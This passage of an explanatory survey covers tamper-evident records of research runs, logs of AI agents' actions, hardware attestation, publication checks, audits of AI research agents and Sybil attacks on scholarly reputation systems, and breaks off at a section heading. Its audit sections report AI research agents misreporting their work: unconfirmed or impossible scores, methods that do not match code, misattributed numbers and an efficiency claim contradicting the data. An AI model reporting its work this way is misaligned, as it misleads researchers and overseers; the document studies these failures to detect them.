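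K-Veritas registers every run with the signing service when it ends, including runs that fail or that the author interrupts. The final record gives the number of runs made and the number kept. But an author could make 20 runs without K-Veritas, note the best seed and repeat that run with K-Veritas. The record would then show one run made and one run kept, as the Llama 2 record does.

Authors could try a seed in secret before registering it, so a seed that nobody could have known beforehand would be a better safeguard. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program…*, Panossian (2026) timestamped the analysis plan for an experiment on language models, then assigned formats using a random number that NIST published almost two hours later. Authors could draw their seeds from the same source.

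They would also have to disclose every plan they abandoned, or they could keep registering new ones until they got a seed that gave the result they wanted. Panossian sealed the plan four times and abandoned the first three because of technical failures, one of them after collecting all 320 model responses. The paper describes all four attempts and says Panossian abandoned the first three before reading any results.

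### Logs of AI agents' actions

An AI research agent can try many analyses in an hour and report only one, so K-Veritas can also log what agents do. At the start of a session, the signing service signs a list of the kinds of action that the log must cover, such as running a tool, writing a file or starting another agent. Each action becomes an entry in a chain:

link *j* = Hash(entry *j* ‖ link *j* − 1)

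The service signs the last link in the chain, so deleting the fourth of ten analyses would change every link from that point on and the signature would no longer match. K-Veritas saves each entry before the action takes effect, so an agent cannot act first and skip the log. Each entry also names the agent responsible, which stops an operator from later blaming another agent.

The log covers only actions of the listed kinds that pass through the recorder. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for records of AI decisions, warns that a missing entry does not prove that nothing happened.

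The security of a signed log also depends on who holds the signing key. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) acknowledges that an operator with access to both the database and the key could rewrite the log and re-sign it. Only someone who had kept an earlier copy could then prove the change. K-Veritas avoids this weakness by leaving the key with the outside service.

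### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps a program and its memory separate from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a built-in key. Keita and Homan plan to add this hardware attestation to K-Veritas because it would make tampering with the operating system much less useful.

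Schnabl and colleagues ran three AI benchmarks on secure hardware in Amazon's cloud. The hardware signed a statement that linked hashes of the model, test code and dataset to the score, and their design publishes this statement in a transparency log. Outsiders can check the score even if the model and the test questions stay secret. But the prototype could not use a GPU and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU.

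Newer chips have removed most of that slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protection slowed well-configured models by 1 to 3 per cent when they answered questions, and slowed training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13 per cent. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in the field, and did not measure security. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that protection made responses take roughly 21 to 30 per cent longer on the H100, an older Nvidia chip.

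Ordinary hardware attestation shows what software the protected area contained at the start, but not what happened afterwards. An attacker who exploited a bug in a machine learning library could change the results during the run. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, close much of this gap with a monitor inside the protected area. The monitor checks attempted writes to memory outside the program's temporary workspace and jumps to code addresses the program computes as it runs. A flag starts at 1 and drops to 0 if anything other than the requested operation interferes. The hardware then signs the flag together with hashes of the input and output. Requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The team has not yet shown how much the monitor would slow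 a large language model.

These systems also assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that secure hardware is not designed to withstand someone with physical access, which is a problem when the author owns the computer. Renting a machine from a cloud company helps if readers trust the company and the chip's maker. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on systems with several Blackwell GPUs, the signed evidence also leaves out some of the software that connects them.

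Even perfect hardware would run a script that adds three points to the measured accuracy. The attestation would correctly show that the script produced the reported number, so somebody still has to read the code.

### Spot checks and ordinary logs

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that replays randomly chosen steps of a model's training. Each step is one of thousands of small updates to the model's parameters. The software records every update in a signed chain, with hashes of the data and a fingerprint of the parameters before and after. If it replays each update with probability *p*, the chance that *k* false updates all escape replay is (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1 per cent, 300 false updates would all escape about 5 per cent of the time.

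For a model with two billion parameters, Liu and Sharma's system added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. Unlike K-Veritas, it also lets readers check whether the test questions were in the training data. But the fast version relies on a disguised signing program on the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the trainer cannot imitate or modify it. K-Veritas has much the same problem with its observer.

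*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) makes a simpler proposal that needs no new software. Authors would submit the logs that their training software already keeps, and reviewers would check them against the paper. Authors would also submit the model's predictions and the code that scores them, so that a reviewer could recompute the reported figures. Five experienced reviewers tried this, taking about five minutes for a short script and between 45 minutes and an hour for a longer one.

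The approach is appealing partly because authors can share logs even when they cannot share code. The share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading conferences that Hicsonmez and colleagues studied. One of these, CVPR, introduced optional log uploads in 2026, though mainly to track how much computing power authors use.

The checks would catch copying errors and faulty scoring code, which are probably more common than outright fraud. They are much weaker against someone determined to cheat. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that authors could forge the predictions, and a language model could write a convincing log as easily as a convincing table. K-Veritas makes it harder to alter a log afterwards but does not recompute the scores, so a conference could reasonably use it alongside the checks.

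### Results from a company's model

Many experiments consist of sending questions to a company's language model over the internet. K-Veritas can record what the author's computer received, but the company generally does not sign the model's answers. Panossian timestamped nearly everything but could not prove that there had been no undisclosed requests to the model, partly because the provider's responses were "not publicly signed". An author could also invent the answers and feed them to the analysis program.

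*AEX* (2026) proposes a signature that links each request to its answer. This would expose invented answers, but it would not prove which model wrote the real ones. A provider might quietly use a cheaper model for some requests, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that users cannot detect occasional substitutions from the text alone. It proposes a mathematical proof that the named model generated the answer, without revealing the model's parameters. Cohere already offers something similar through secure hardware. Customers of its encrypted service can get an attestation certificate for each response, according to the company's *Verifying deployment*.

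### Microscopes, cameras and samples

A biologist's result begins with a sample, and the first digital record is often an image or a file from an instrument. The instrument can sign that file. The main standard for images, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed history called a Content Credential. This history can show which device or software made the image, when it was made, and how it was later edited.

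The Office of Research Integrity lists several ways this can fail. Some websites strip the credential from the file, and many instruments never create one. An author can photograph somebody else's image and present the photograph as an original. The credential can also show that an author adjusted the contrast, but not whether the aim was to make a faint band clearer or to hide it. Signers may also be concerned because the certificates behind credentials can reveal who they are. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* describes work on hiding the signer's identity, which journals with anonymous review would probably need.

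None of this shows what was under the microscope. Suppose an author photographs untreated cells and labels them "treated with the drug". The microscope signs the image, the time is right and nobody has edited a pixel, but the paper is false. A laboratory could make this harder by having a second person label the samples with codes and sign the list before anyone takes a picture. The author would then need an accomplice or have to swap the samples unnoticed.

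### Burden, secrecy and central control

Some researchers will object to another requirement. Keita and Homan reply that adding a prefix to a command is about as much work as installing a logging tool. That may be true for a single author, but somebody must also run a signing service that stays reliable when thousands of papers arrive at the same deadline. Keita and Homan propose starting with voluntary records and a badge, and they expect a full requirement to take three to eight years.

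Companies may not want to reveal their code or hardware, so Keita and Homan would let them submit a minimal record with only the final results, times, software versions and random seeds. This record would leave out the evidence that distinguishes a real run from a script that prints numbers, so a badge would have to show which kind of record the paper has.

Keita and Homan take most seriously the objection that a single signing service would have too much power over which results count as evidence. They want an independent nonprofit to maintain the standard and several organisations to sign records. They also say that a record should only inform reviewers, who could still accept a paper without one. Yet in the last phase of their plan, conferences would reject papers without a record before review or examine them more closely. Authors would then need a choice of services, because a refusal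 or breakdown at the only one could keep a sound paper out of the conference.

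## Linking each claim to its evidence and to the version approved

Suppose a trial finds that a drug helps patients under 65 and has no clear effect in older ones. The draft paper states that the drug helped patients under 65. The senior author checks the sentence against the data, approves the draft and signs it. A week later, somebody shortens the sentence to "The drug helped patients". The data, the K-Veritas record of the analysis and the signature on the earlier draft are still valid, but nobody has approved the new sentence.

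The hashes would reveal the change only if somebody compared them. Tiltack and colleagues want publishing software to make that comparison every time. No standards body has adopted their research specification, PAC-2026, which allows publication only if six conditions hold for the exact version about to appear.

### Six conditions for one version

| Condition | What the exact version needs |
|---|---|
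| Evidence | Links from its claims to authenticated evidence, as the publisher's policy requires |
| Analyses | A record of every required analysis, with its output or proof that it did not run |
| Measurement | A statement that the authors made a required measurement, did not make it, or cannot verify it |
| Approval | A current, authenticated decision by an authorised person about this version and its limitations |
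| Presentation | A public page with the same claim, limitations and status as the record |
| History | A sequence of corrections, challenges and withdrawals that leaves earlier entries intact |

Each check returns "pass", "fail" or "cannot verify". If all six pass, the software gets a single-use permit to publish; any other result blocks publication. The checks are not combined into an overall score because a high score could hide a serious problem. The shortened sentence, for example, might pass every check except approval and score five out of six, but good data cannot show that the senior author accepted the new wording. Approval likewise cannot replace a missing analysis.

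The measurement check covers only disclosure, so authors who admit that they did not make a measurement can still pass it.

The shortened sentence would go through PAC-2026 like this:

1. The software computes a hash of the original version, including its claims, evidence links and required analyses. The senior author's approval names that hash.
2. The edit produces a new version with a different hash.
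3. The approval check finds a genuine approval for the old version and returns "fail". If the software cannot establish how the two versions are related, it returns "cannot verify". Relabelling the old approval as an approval of the new version does not work either, because the approval names the old hash.
4. The senior author can approve the new version, but all six checks must then run again.

If the original wording were restored, the software would have to run the checks again and issue a new permit rather than reinstate an old one.

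A careless senior author could still approve the shortened sentence. It would link to the same genuine data, and all six checks could pass. PAC-2026 would establish who approved the overstatement but would not prevent it.

### Model checks and a comparison with in-toto

Tiltack and colleagues tested the rules with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. Across ten small models, it explored 110,764 states and found no violation. The team also ran 76 deliberately faulty configurations, and each produced either the expected violation or a blind spot the team had predicted. These runs show that the models can expose mistakes. But the models assume that the individual checks work correctly, and six of the models come unchanged from an earlier version, so those six do not test the newer timing rules.

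Those timing rules fix an actual mistake. The previous version had accepted an authentication proof dated before the decision it was supposed to prove. The current one requires this order:

evidence cutoff ≤ decision ≤ proof of the decision ≤ verification ≤ start of permit < end of permit

The team also built a rival publishing system around in-toto, a standard for recording and checking the steps in a software supply chain. They added a program that applies rules and a database that stores what the system publishes. Tests of the rival exposed three gaps:

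| Gap in the rival system | Correct decisions before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| It accepted malformed measurement statements | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| It accepted a proof that expired at the moment of verification | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| It accepted missing or substituted analyses | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

PAC-2026 decided all 21 cases correctly, but the team chose the cases after studying the code of both systems. The gaps are in the team's own construction and do not show a defect in in-toto itself, and a few extra rules closed them all. The results are most useful as a list of mistakes to avoid when building such a system.

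No outside group has built PAC-2026 from the specification alone and tested its version against the original. In an in-house test, several programs gave the expected answer in all 183 scored cases, but developers had used AI to help align the programs beforehand. The programs also gave the same answer in a case where the specification was ambiguous, so matching answers did not prove that the rule was clear. Nobody has tried the system in a newsroom or measured how often approvals go out of date. Tiltack also expects to join the company whose engineers are implementing the wider protocol.

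### Chain-of-Evidence

PAC-2026 leaves publishers to decide what evidence a claim needs. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, propose a general rule called Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim must trace to a source of the right kind:

| Claim | Source it must trace to |
|---|---|
| An earlier paper found X | A real paper whose content fits the description |
| The method scored 87.3% | A log, measurement or other recorded output |
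| The model has three layers | The code that builds the model |
| The method beats the old one by 5% | Other supported claims, through reasoning that a reader can check |

ScientistOne is an AI research system that applies the rule as it writes. It first produces an outline in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to its source, such as a line in the experiment log. Ordinary code checks that the tagged items exist and that the main score is right, while a language model looks for contradictions and exaggeration. After drafting the paper, the system checks each claim against its source again and rewrites or removes those that fail.

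Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers by ScientistOne and four other AI systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, using the same underlying language model. The auditors reran the code, looked up the references and had language models compare each method section with the code.

| System | Scores not confirmed | References not found | Methods that did not match the code |
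|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 7 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 10 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 7 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 1 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 10 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 3 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 3 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 1 of 15 |

One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another reported a score within about 3 per cent of the correct value but described an algorithm that its code did not contain. Rerunning the code would not by itself have revealed the missing algorithm, which was the larger problem.

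Not every failure in the table is a false claim. Some AutoResearchClaw programs crashed because helper files were missing, and AI Scientist-v2 was a poor fit for the benchmark, which partly explains its mismatched methods. ScientistOne had an advantage because the same team designed both it and the audit. Even so, one of its papers described a search guided by a language model when the code implemented a fixed routing procedure.

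A separate check of ScientistOne's numbers matched 627 of 639 (98 per cent) to the log lines in their tags. The check allowed a generous difference of 5 per cent, so an accuracy of 81.8 per cent in the log could appear as 84.8 per cent in the paper and still pass.

The audit's reference check has a different weakness. It confirms that a cited paper exists, but not that the paper supports the sentence citing it.

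### Traceable and supported

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose auditing AI research agents claim by claim, with separate measures for tracing and support:

- coverage = claims with a complete path to a source / all claims
- soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations

If a report makes ten claims, each with one citation to a real paper, and four of those papers do not support the claims they are cited for, coverage is 100 per cent and soundness is 60 per cent. Rasheed and colleagues also propose measuring how many conflicts between sources the report discloses and how long an expert needs to check a claim. They have not yet tested the measures in an experiment, and their worked figures are only illustrations.

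They argue that a log of an agent's actions is not enough for such an audit. In one case they recount, an AI system was asked to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23 per cent more computation, yet its report presented the result as a gain in efficiency. A link from each number to the log would have been correct, but the log did not explain why higher accuracy should count as greater efficiency.

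### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number can also come from a real source that is the wrong one. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each worked on fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity, which might mean the agents were inventing results.

The researchers took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for each in the agent's files. After they excluded settings and extraction errors, 211 reported results remained. Of these, 158 had the right source and 53 did not. For 47 of the 53, the number was in the files but belonged to something else. One paper reported the baseline's score as that of its new method. Another gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, when the only 1.57 in the files was a step's running time in seconds.

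The other six numbers were not in the files, but some came from earlier literature and others may have been calculations that the agent never saved. The researchers could not classify any of them as fabricated. After correction for the sampling method, about 81 per cent of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. The finding covers one benchmark, and the agents may have invented things other than numbers.

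Searching the files for a matching value is therefore a poor test. It accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the file:

score = shared words / √(words near the claim × different words in both places together)

If there are 9 words near the claim, 12 different words in total and 4 in common, the score is 4 / √(9 × 12), or about 0.38, which is above the threshold of 0.12. The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly altered numbers and certifies the original only if it scores higher than all of them. This guards against chance matches in files full of similar values.

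The checker certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them had the right source. Of the 126 it did not certify, 80 were also traceable, so a reader who treated "not certified" as "false" would usually be wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of the correct numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the checker's 7. In a comparison on numbers not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both the checker and the model accepted were right.

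### Recomputing a number as the agent types it

The checker has to guess which result a number refers to. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, ask the writing agent to specify it. For each number, the agent writes a recipe, a few lines of code that calculate the value from the raw data. In the clinical trial from the first section, 81 of the 120 treated patients recovered, so the recipe would divide 81 by 120 and return 67.5 per cent. If the agent typed 76.5, PaperAnchor would report the mismatch and supply the correct value. For a number printed with *d* decimal places, the test is:

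|recipe's value − printed value| ≤ ½ × 10^(−*d*)

The recipe must read data that were there before the writing session and have not changed since. It cannot simply contain the printed number.

Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 drafts, up to six in each, and had an AI agent revise the drafts. Most of the errors made the draft's own method look better.

| Check during revision | Errors left per paper |
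|---|---|
| None | 3.08 |
| PaperAnchor available if the agent chose to run it | 2.96 |
| Random refusal of edits | 2.71 |
| AI audit of the finished paper | 0.12 |
| PaperAnchor running automatically | 0 |

The timing of the check mattered more than whether it blocked the edit, since a message after each edit worked equally well. The agent corrected errors that had made its results look better, even when its instructions told it to protect the main results. An automatic check is especially useful because AI reviewers often notice a wrong number but barely lower the paper's score.

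All the planted errors involved numbers with correct recipes, which made them easy for PaperAnchor to catch. Nguyen and Bagci also examined 300 numbers that agents had written without planted errors. People who recomputed a subset by hand found 16 mistakes, of which PaperAnchor caught 14. In the two it missed, the recipe calculated something close to what the sentence described. For example, one paper reported 14 data series and the recipe also counted 14, but two were variants of others, so the correct count was 12. PaperAnchor also flagged about one in eight of the numbers that two AI auditors had agreed were correct.

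### Judging whether the evidence fits

A person or another model can compare a recipe with the sentence, but seeing the recipe may bias them. In an earlier audit, Nguyen and Bagci's auditors could read the recipes. A second audit, done without the recipes, contradicted 17 of the 40 errors reported in the first. In about 10 of those 17 cases, the first auditor had followed a recipe for the wrong quantity.

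Even careful judges disagree. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, two people gave the same label to 45 of 48 numbers, but when one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, only 15 matched. The choice of AI judge made a larger difference. On a sample of 30 papers, the benchmark's official judge passed 6 on integrity, while a second judge using the same criteria passed 12.

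For an important claim, it is safer to have someone work out the answer from the raw data before seeing the author's link or recipe. In the drug trial, that person would look for a benefit among patients over 65 and find no clear effect, even if the sentence "The drug helped patients" had many valid approvals.

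## Sybil attacks on vouching and reputation

Twenty signatures on a claim are worth more than one only if twenty different people made them. In a Sybil attack, one person signs with many keys. An archive can try to prevent this by requiring a member to vouch for each newcomer, or by giving each account a reputation score based on its record and what others think of it. Both methods rely on existing accounts to judge new ones, and an attacker may own some of the existing accounts.

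### Accounts without a central authority

Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* showed that a large network without a central authority cannot reliably stop one participant from posing as many. Participants in such a network know one another only through messages. They can test a new account themselves or rely on accounts they have already accepted.

A typical test is a puzzle. The tester sends the account a random number *y*, and the account has to find *x* and *z* such that the last *n* bits of this hash are all zero:

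hash(*x* ‖ *y* ‖ *z*)

The only way to solve the puzzle is trial and error. Each extra zero bit required doubles the expected work, while checking an answer takes a single hash. If two accounts each solve a puzzle in the time one computer needs to solve one, the accounts are probably using two computers.

Douceur proved four limits on such tests and on vouching:

- An attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ accounts.
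- If the tests do not all happen at the same time, an attacker can pass as any number of accounts by using the same computer for one after another.
- If a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, an attacker who controls *q* accepted accounts can add as many more as they like.
- If honest participants do not coordinate their tests, even an attacker with the weakest computer can pass as several accounts. With 1,000 honest participants and a rule of ten vouchers, the attacker can pass as 100.

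A system could escape all four only if everyone had nearly the same computing power, all the tests happened at once, and the number of vouchers required exceeded the total number of attackers. A scholarly archive cannot test everyone at once, because newcomers arrive every day.

An authority that gives each person exactly one identity would prevent Sybil attacks. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority would have to check people by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and would have to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

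### Why a reputation score needs a starting point

A reputation function takes a network of endorsements, such as citations, and gives every account a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the accounts doesn't change them. PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, is symmetric in its basic form. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, meaning that for every such function there are networks in which somebody can gain by adding fake accounts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) builds on this result.

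Suppose a famous chemist has the highest score in a network of 100 researchers. An attacker creates a fake account for each researcher and copies the endorsements between the real researchers to the matching fake accounts. The network now has two identical halves. A scoring function that ignores names must give the fake chemist the same score as the real one, so the attacker owns an account that ties for first place.

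An asymmetric function can avoid this by counting only endorsements that lead back to seeds, which are accounts that people trust for some outside reason. The copied half has no such endorsements, so all its accounts score zero until the attacker persuades a real researcher to endorse one. Cheng and Friedman showed that some asymmetric functions are sybilproof. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues later proposed stricter requirements, aimed at especially profitable attacks, in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021).

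Somebody has to choose the seeds, which brings back a little of the central authority the designers wanted to avoid. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes an inherent trade-off in reputation systems between suiting many kinds of contribution, needing no trusted party and resisting Sybil attacks.

### Counting the links to fake accounts

An attacker can create a million fake accounts in an afternoon but cannot easily get a million real people to link to them. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) uses this difference to limit the number of fakes, and calls a link between an honest account and a fake one an attack edge.

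In SybilGuard, each account traces a path of *w* steps through the network, and an existing account accepts a newcomer if their paths cross. Paths that reach an account by the same link always leave it by the same link. All the paths that come from fake accounts over one attack edge therefore merge into one, and a path of *w* steps has room for at most *w* newcomers. With *g* attack edges and *n* honest accounts:

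fake accounts accepted ≤ *g* × *w*, where *w* grows roughly as √*n* × log *n*

The paths have to be this long so that two honest accounts' paths will almost certainly cross. In a network of a million accounts, √*n* is 1,000, so a single attack edge could let in a thousand fake accounts or more. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues acknowledge that SybilGuard can admit many fake accounts, and their later protocol, SybilLimit, reduces the bound to roughly log *n* for each attack edge.

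Both bounds assume that there are few attack edges and that honest accounts are so well connected that a random path soon reaches any part of the network. Prost cites work showing that attacks on the thinly connected outskirts defeat methods of this kind. Science may fit both assumptions poorly. If co-authorship counts as a link, paper mills already sell attack edges. An honest group in a small field, whose members mostly cite one another, can look much like a cluster of fakes.

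### One voucher in ClawXiv

No authority checks who ClawXiv's authors are. To keep out spam, Kornai plans to index a bundle only if at least one author already in the index signs a statement vouching for it. A newcomer with nobody to vouch for them can instead solve a puzzle that takes one processor about an hour. Kornai considers this work negligible for a genuine scholar but prohibitive for a bulk spammer.

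Imagine that a member vouches for one stranger's bundle, out of carelessness or for money. The stranger is now an indexed author and can vouch for others. If each new key vouches for two more, the tree grows like this:

| Round | New keys | Total keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 16,383 |

A program could finish all this in minutes. The first key could also vouch for 10,000 bundles by itself, but in a tree no key vouches for more than two, which looks normal. Requiring three vouchers would hardly help, because the attacker would need only three keys to start.

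An attacker can get a first key into the index without a careless member's help, by solving a puzzle that takes one CPU-hour. As Kornai describes the rule, that key can then vouch for everything else. Allowing entry by either puzzle or voucher is therefore weaker than allowing only one of them. Kornai could close this gap by not letting authors who got in by puzzle vouch for others. Each submission without a genuine voucher would then take a CPU-hour.

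Large cloud companies charge roughly five cents an hour for one processor core. If the puzzle used plain SHA-256, a rented graphics chip would solve it for less, because such chips compute SHA-256 hundreds of times faster than a single core. The table assumes that the chip is 500 times faster and costs $0.89 an hour, the rate paid in the *Attestable Audits* experiment.

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
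| 10,000 submissions: one puzzle, then vouching | $0.05 |
| 10,000 submissions: a puzzle for each, on a graphics chip | about $18 |
| 10,000 submissions: a puzzle for each, on ordinary processors | $500 |
| One first-author place from a paper mill (median) | $788 |

Even the most expensive flood costs less than one authorship. A ClawXiv entry is worth much less to a paper mill's customers than a journal article, but at these prices it doesn't have to be worth much. Harder puzzles would mostly hurt honest people. A puzzle that made one submission cost $788 would take 15,760 CPU-hours, or 82 days on a student's eight-core laptop.

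Because the vouching statements are signed, someone who discovers one fake can follow the signatures to the rest of the tree, and ClawXiv could remove the whole branch. This might also remove any honest newcomers the careless member had vouched for.

### Making people answer for those they admit

ClawXiv's members lose nothing when they vouch for a fake. MagMell, a reputation system for open scientific publishing that Prost has designed but not built, would penalize members who do this. A member who vouches for a newcomer would stake part of their own reputation for a year, and would lose that stake if the network found during the year that the newcomer was running fake accounts or colluding. Each member could vouch for five newcomers a year, and new accounts could not vouch for anyone during a 26-week probation.

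The quota and the probation slow an attacker considerably. If one corrupt member and all the resulting fakes vouched for as many others as the rules allowed, the tree would have 160 fake accounts after a year and 4,340 after two, and would pass 10,000 after two and a half. The stakes should slow this growth further, because each fake must lock up reputation of its own, which it can earn only through recognition from accounts the network trusts. Prost has not yet set the size of the stake. The stake would do little to deter a member who is about to leave research, or one whom a mill pays more than the reputation is worth.

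Liability also makes honest members cautious about vouching. A professor will vouch for a doctoral student they see every day. A self-taught researcher in a town without a university has to ask strangers, who would take on that liability and gain nothing from it.

Probation burdens every honest newcomer, but without it anyone with a bad record could drop the account and start again, which is called whitewashing. Prost notes that Friedman and Resnick showed that distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when people can easily get new pseudonyms. The alternative is a pseudonym that each person gets free but cannot replace.

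MagMell also uses trusted seeds, in five separate sets. A lottery picks the seeds from different fields and types of institution and replaces a fifth of them every year. To keep leading groups from choosing one another indefinitely, a fifth of the seats are open to all full members, whatever their reputation. The system calculates an account's trust from each set and takes the median, so an attacker who captured two sets could not push the result outside the range given by the other three. Researchers still start with little trust if nobody near a seed has cited them.

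Universities could vouch for their staff with a stricter check than the email one that the OpenReview impostors passed. But relying on universities alone would shut out independent scholars, people between jobs and anyone whose institution is not on the list.

MagMell therefore admits newcomers in several ways. A newcomer can get a voucher from a member or an institution, or offer proof of being a unique person. Someone with none of these can still publish, and the network admits them if their work gains enough recognition from at least two research communities over 26 weeks. MagMell charges no entry fee, because a fee would exclude researchers with little money. Prost acknowledges that isolated researchers may wait a long time for recognition and that attackers may try to fake it.

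### One credential per person

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a human being who has no other credential of the same kind. An issuer checks each applicant once. In one common design, the holder's software then creates a different pseudonym for every website:

pseudonym = Hash(secret in the credential ‖ name of the website)

The software proves that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing the secret. A person who tries to open a second account at the same journal gets the same pseudonym, so the journal can refuse the second account. Two journals cannot tell from their pseudonyms that they share a reviewer. A reviewer could therefore stay anonymous and still count only once at each journal.

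Security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or almost 90 agents per person. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government. They want every agent tied to a human, so that others can see when many agents belong to the same person. An archive could then count 90 favourable reviews from one person's agents as a single review.

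The issuer's check is the difficult part. Issuers usually rely on government documents, phone numbers and payment cards, but Reid and colleagues say that such checks are hard to scale, and many people lack one or another of them. Prost mentions "pseudonym parties", events that people attend in person to get a credential. If all the parties take place at the same hour, nobody can collect two, which meets Douceur's condition that the tests be simultaneous. People who are ill, live far away or cannot safely be seen there would have trouble attending. Cancelling a stolen credential is also difficult without a central service that every website consults.

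A personhood credential would stop one person from running twenty reviewer accounts, but a paper mill could still borrow its customers' credentials. The credential also would not help if twenty honest people all repeated a finding from the same dataset.

### Why MagMell ranks by the weakest signal

In MagMell, anyone can publish without prior review, whether or not they have been admitted, and reputation determines which papers readers see first. Prost, a computer scientist in Lyon, published the specification in November 2026. All results so far come from simulated researchers.

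MagMell borrows an idea from HIV treatment, in which doctors give several drugs at once because a virus resistant to one usually remains vulnerable to the others. It combines signals that an attacker would have to fake in different ways. Faking them all would take many identities, human time, reputation put at risk, years of consistent behaviour and support from separate communities. Ideally, a trick that improves one signal makes another worse. For example, citations from fake accounts raise an author's recognition but lower the typical trustworthiness of the people citing that author.

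An author's score is the lowest of the signals. Consider an author who stands at 40 out of 100 for recognition and 70 for the trustworthiness of those who cite them. Each batch of fake citations adds 5 points to recognition and takes 5 from trust:

| Batches | Recognition | Trust | Lowest signal | Average, 70% recognition and 30% trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 49 |
| 1 | 45 | 65 | 45 | 51 |
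| 3 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 5 | 65 | 45 | 45 | 59 |

With the weighted average, every batch adds 2 points, so the attacker gains by continuing to buy. With the lowest signal, buying raises the score only until the two signals are equal. Equal weights would have kept the average at 55 throughout, but to choose them the designer would have had to know in advance how the attack would affect each signal. Taking the lowest signal limits the damage without that knowledge.

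Prost's main theorem makes this general. Let *s*⁰ be the author's honest signals, *g* the amount of each trick the author uses, *C* the table of effects that one unit of each trick has on each signal, and *c* the cost of each trick in the same points. The signals become

*s*(*g*) = *s*⁰ + *C*ᵀ*g*

and the attacker tries to maximise min *s*(*g*) − *c*ᵀ*g*. Now take every set of weights *w* that are not negative, add up to 1 and satisfy

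*Cw* ≤ *c*

With such weights, no trick raises the weighted average by more than it costs. There are two possibilities:

- If no such weights exist, some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than the whole mix costs, and the attacker's gain grows without limit.
- If they do exist, then 0 ≤ gain ≤ max *s*⁰ − min *s*⁰.

In the example, equal weights satisfy the condition even if the fake citations are free, and the gain of 15 points is within the limit of 70 − 40 = 30. An author with 55 on both signals could gain nothing. But if the attacker found a second free trick that raised trust without changing recognition, no weights would satisfy the condition, and alternating the two tricks would raise the score indefinitely.

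Real signals cannot rise indefinitely, and real effects are rarely this regular. Prost also proves a version for small amounts of cheating that does not require regular effects throughout. Whether suitable weights exist depends on the signals and the cost of cheating, and Prost does not claim that they exist for MagMell.

### What counts as a signal

MagMell ranks authors on only one of its signals, the recognition their papers receive each year from trusted accounts. Citations from other fields usually count for more than those from the author's own. The remaining signals are screens, which matter only when something looks very unusual:

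screen = min(1, percentile / 0.02)

An author at the 10th percentile for trustworthy citations passes with a 1, while one at the 1st percentile gets 0.5. Prost's first version ranked everyone on every signal, so it ranked honest people largely by chance. It placed a newcomer who had done nothing at the 89th percentile and a strong, established researcher at the 75th.

One screen flags judgements made too fast. People read about 238 words a minute, so a 7,000-word paper takes nearly half an hour, and somebody who rates it after five minutes cannot have read it properly. This should catch impatient humans and badly written bots, but a program can easily wait half an hour. It also reduces privacy, because the present design makes everyone's reading record public.

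### Fake citations, rings and floods in simulation

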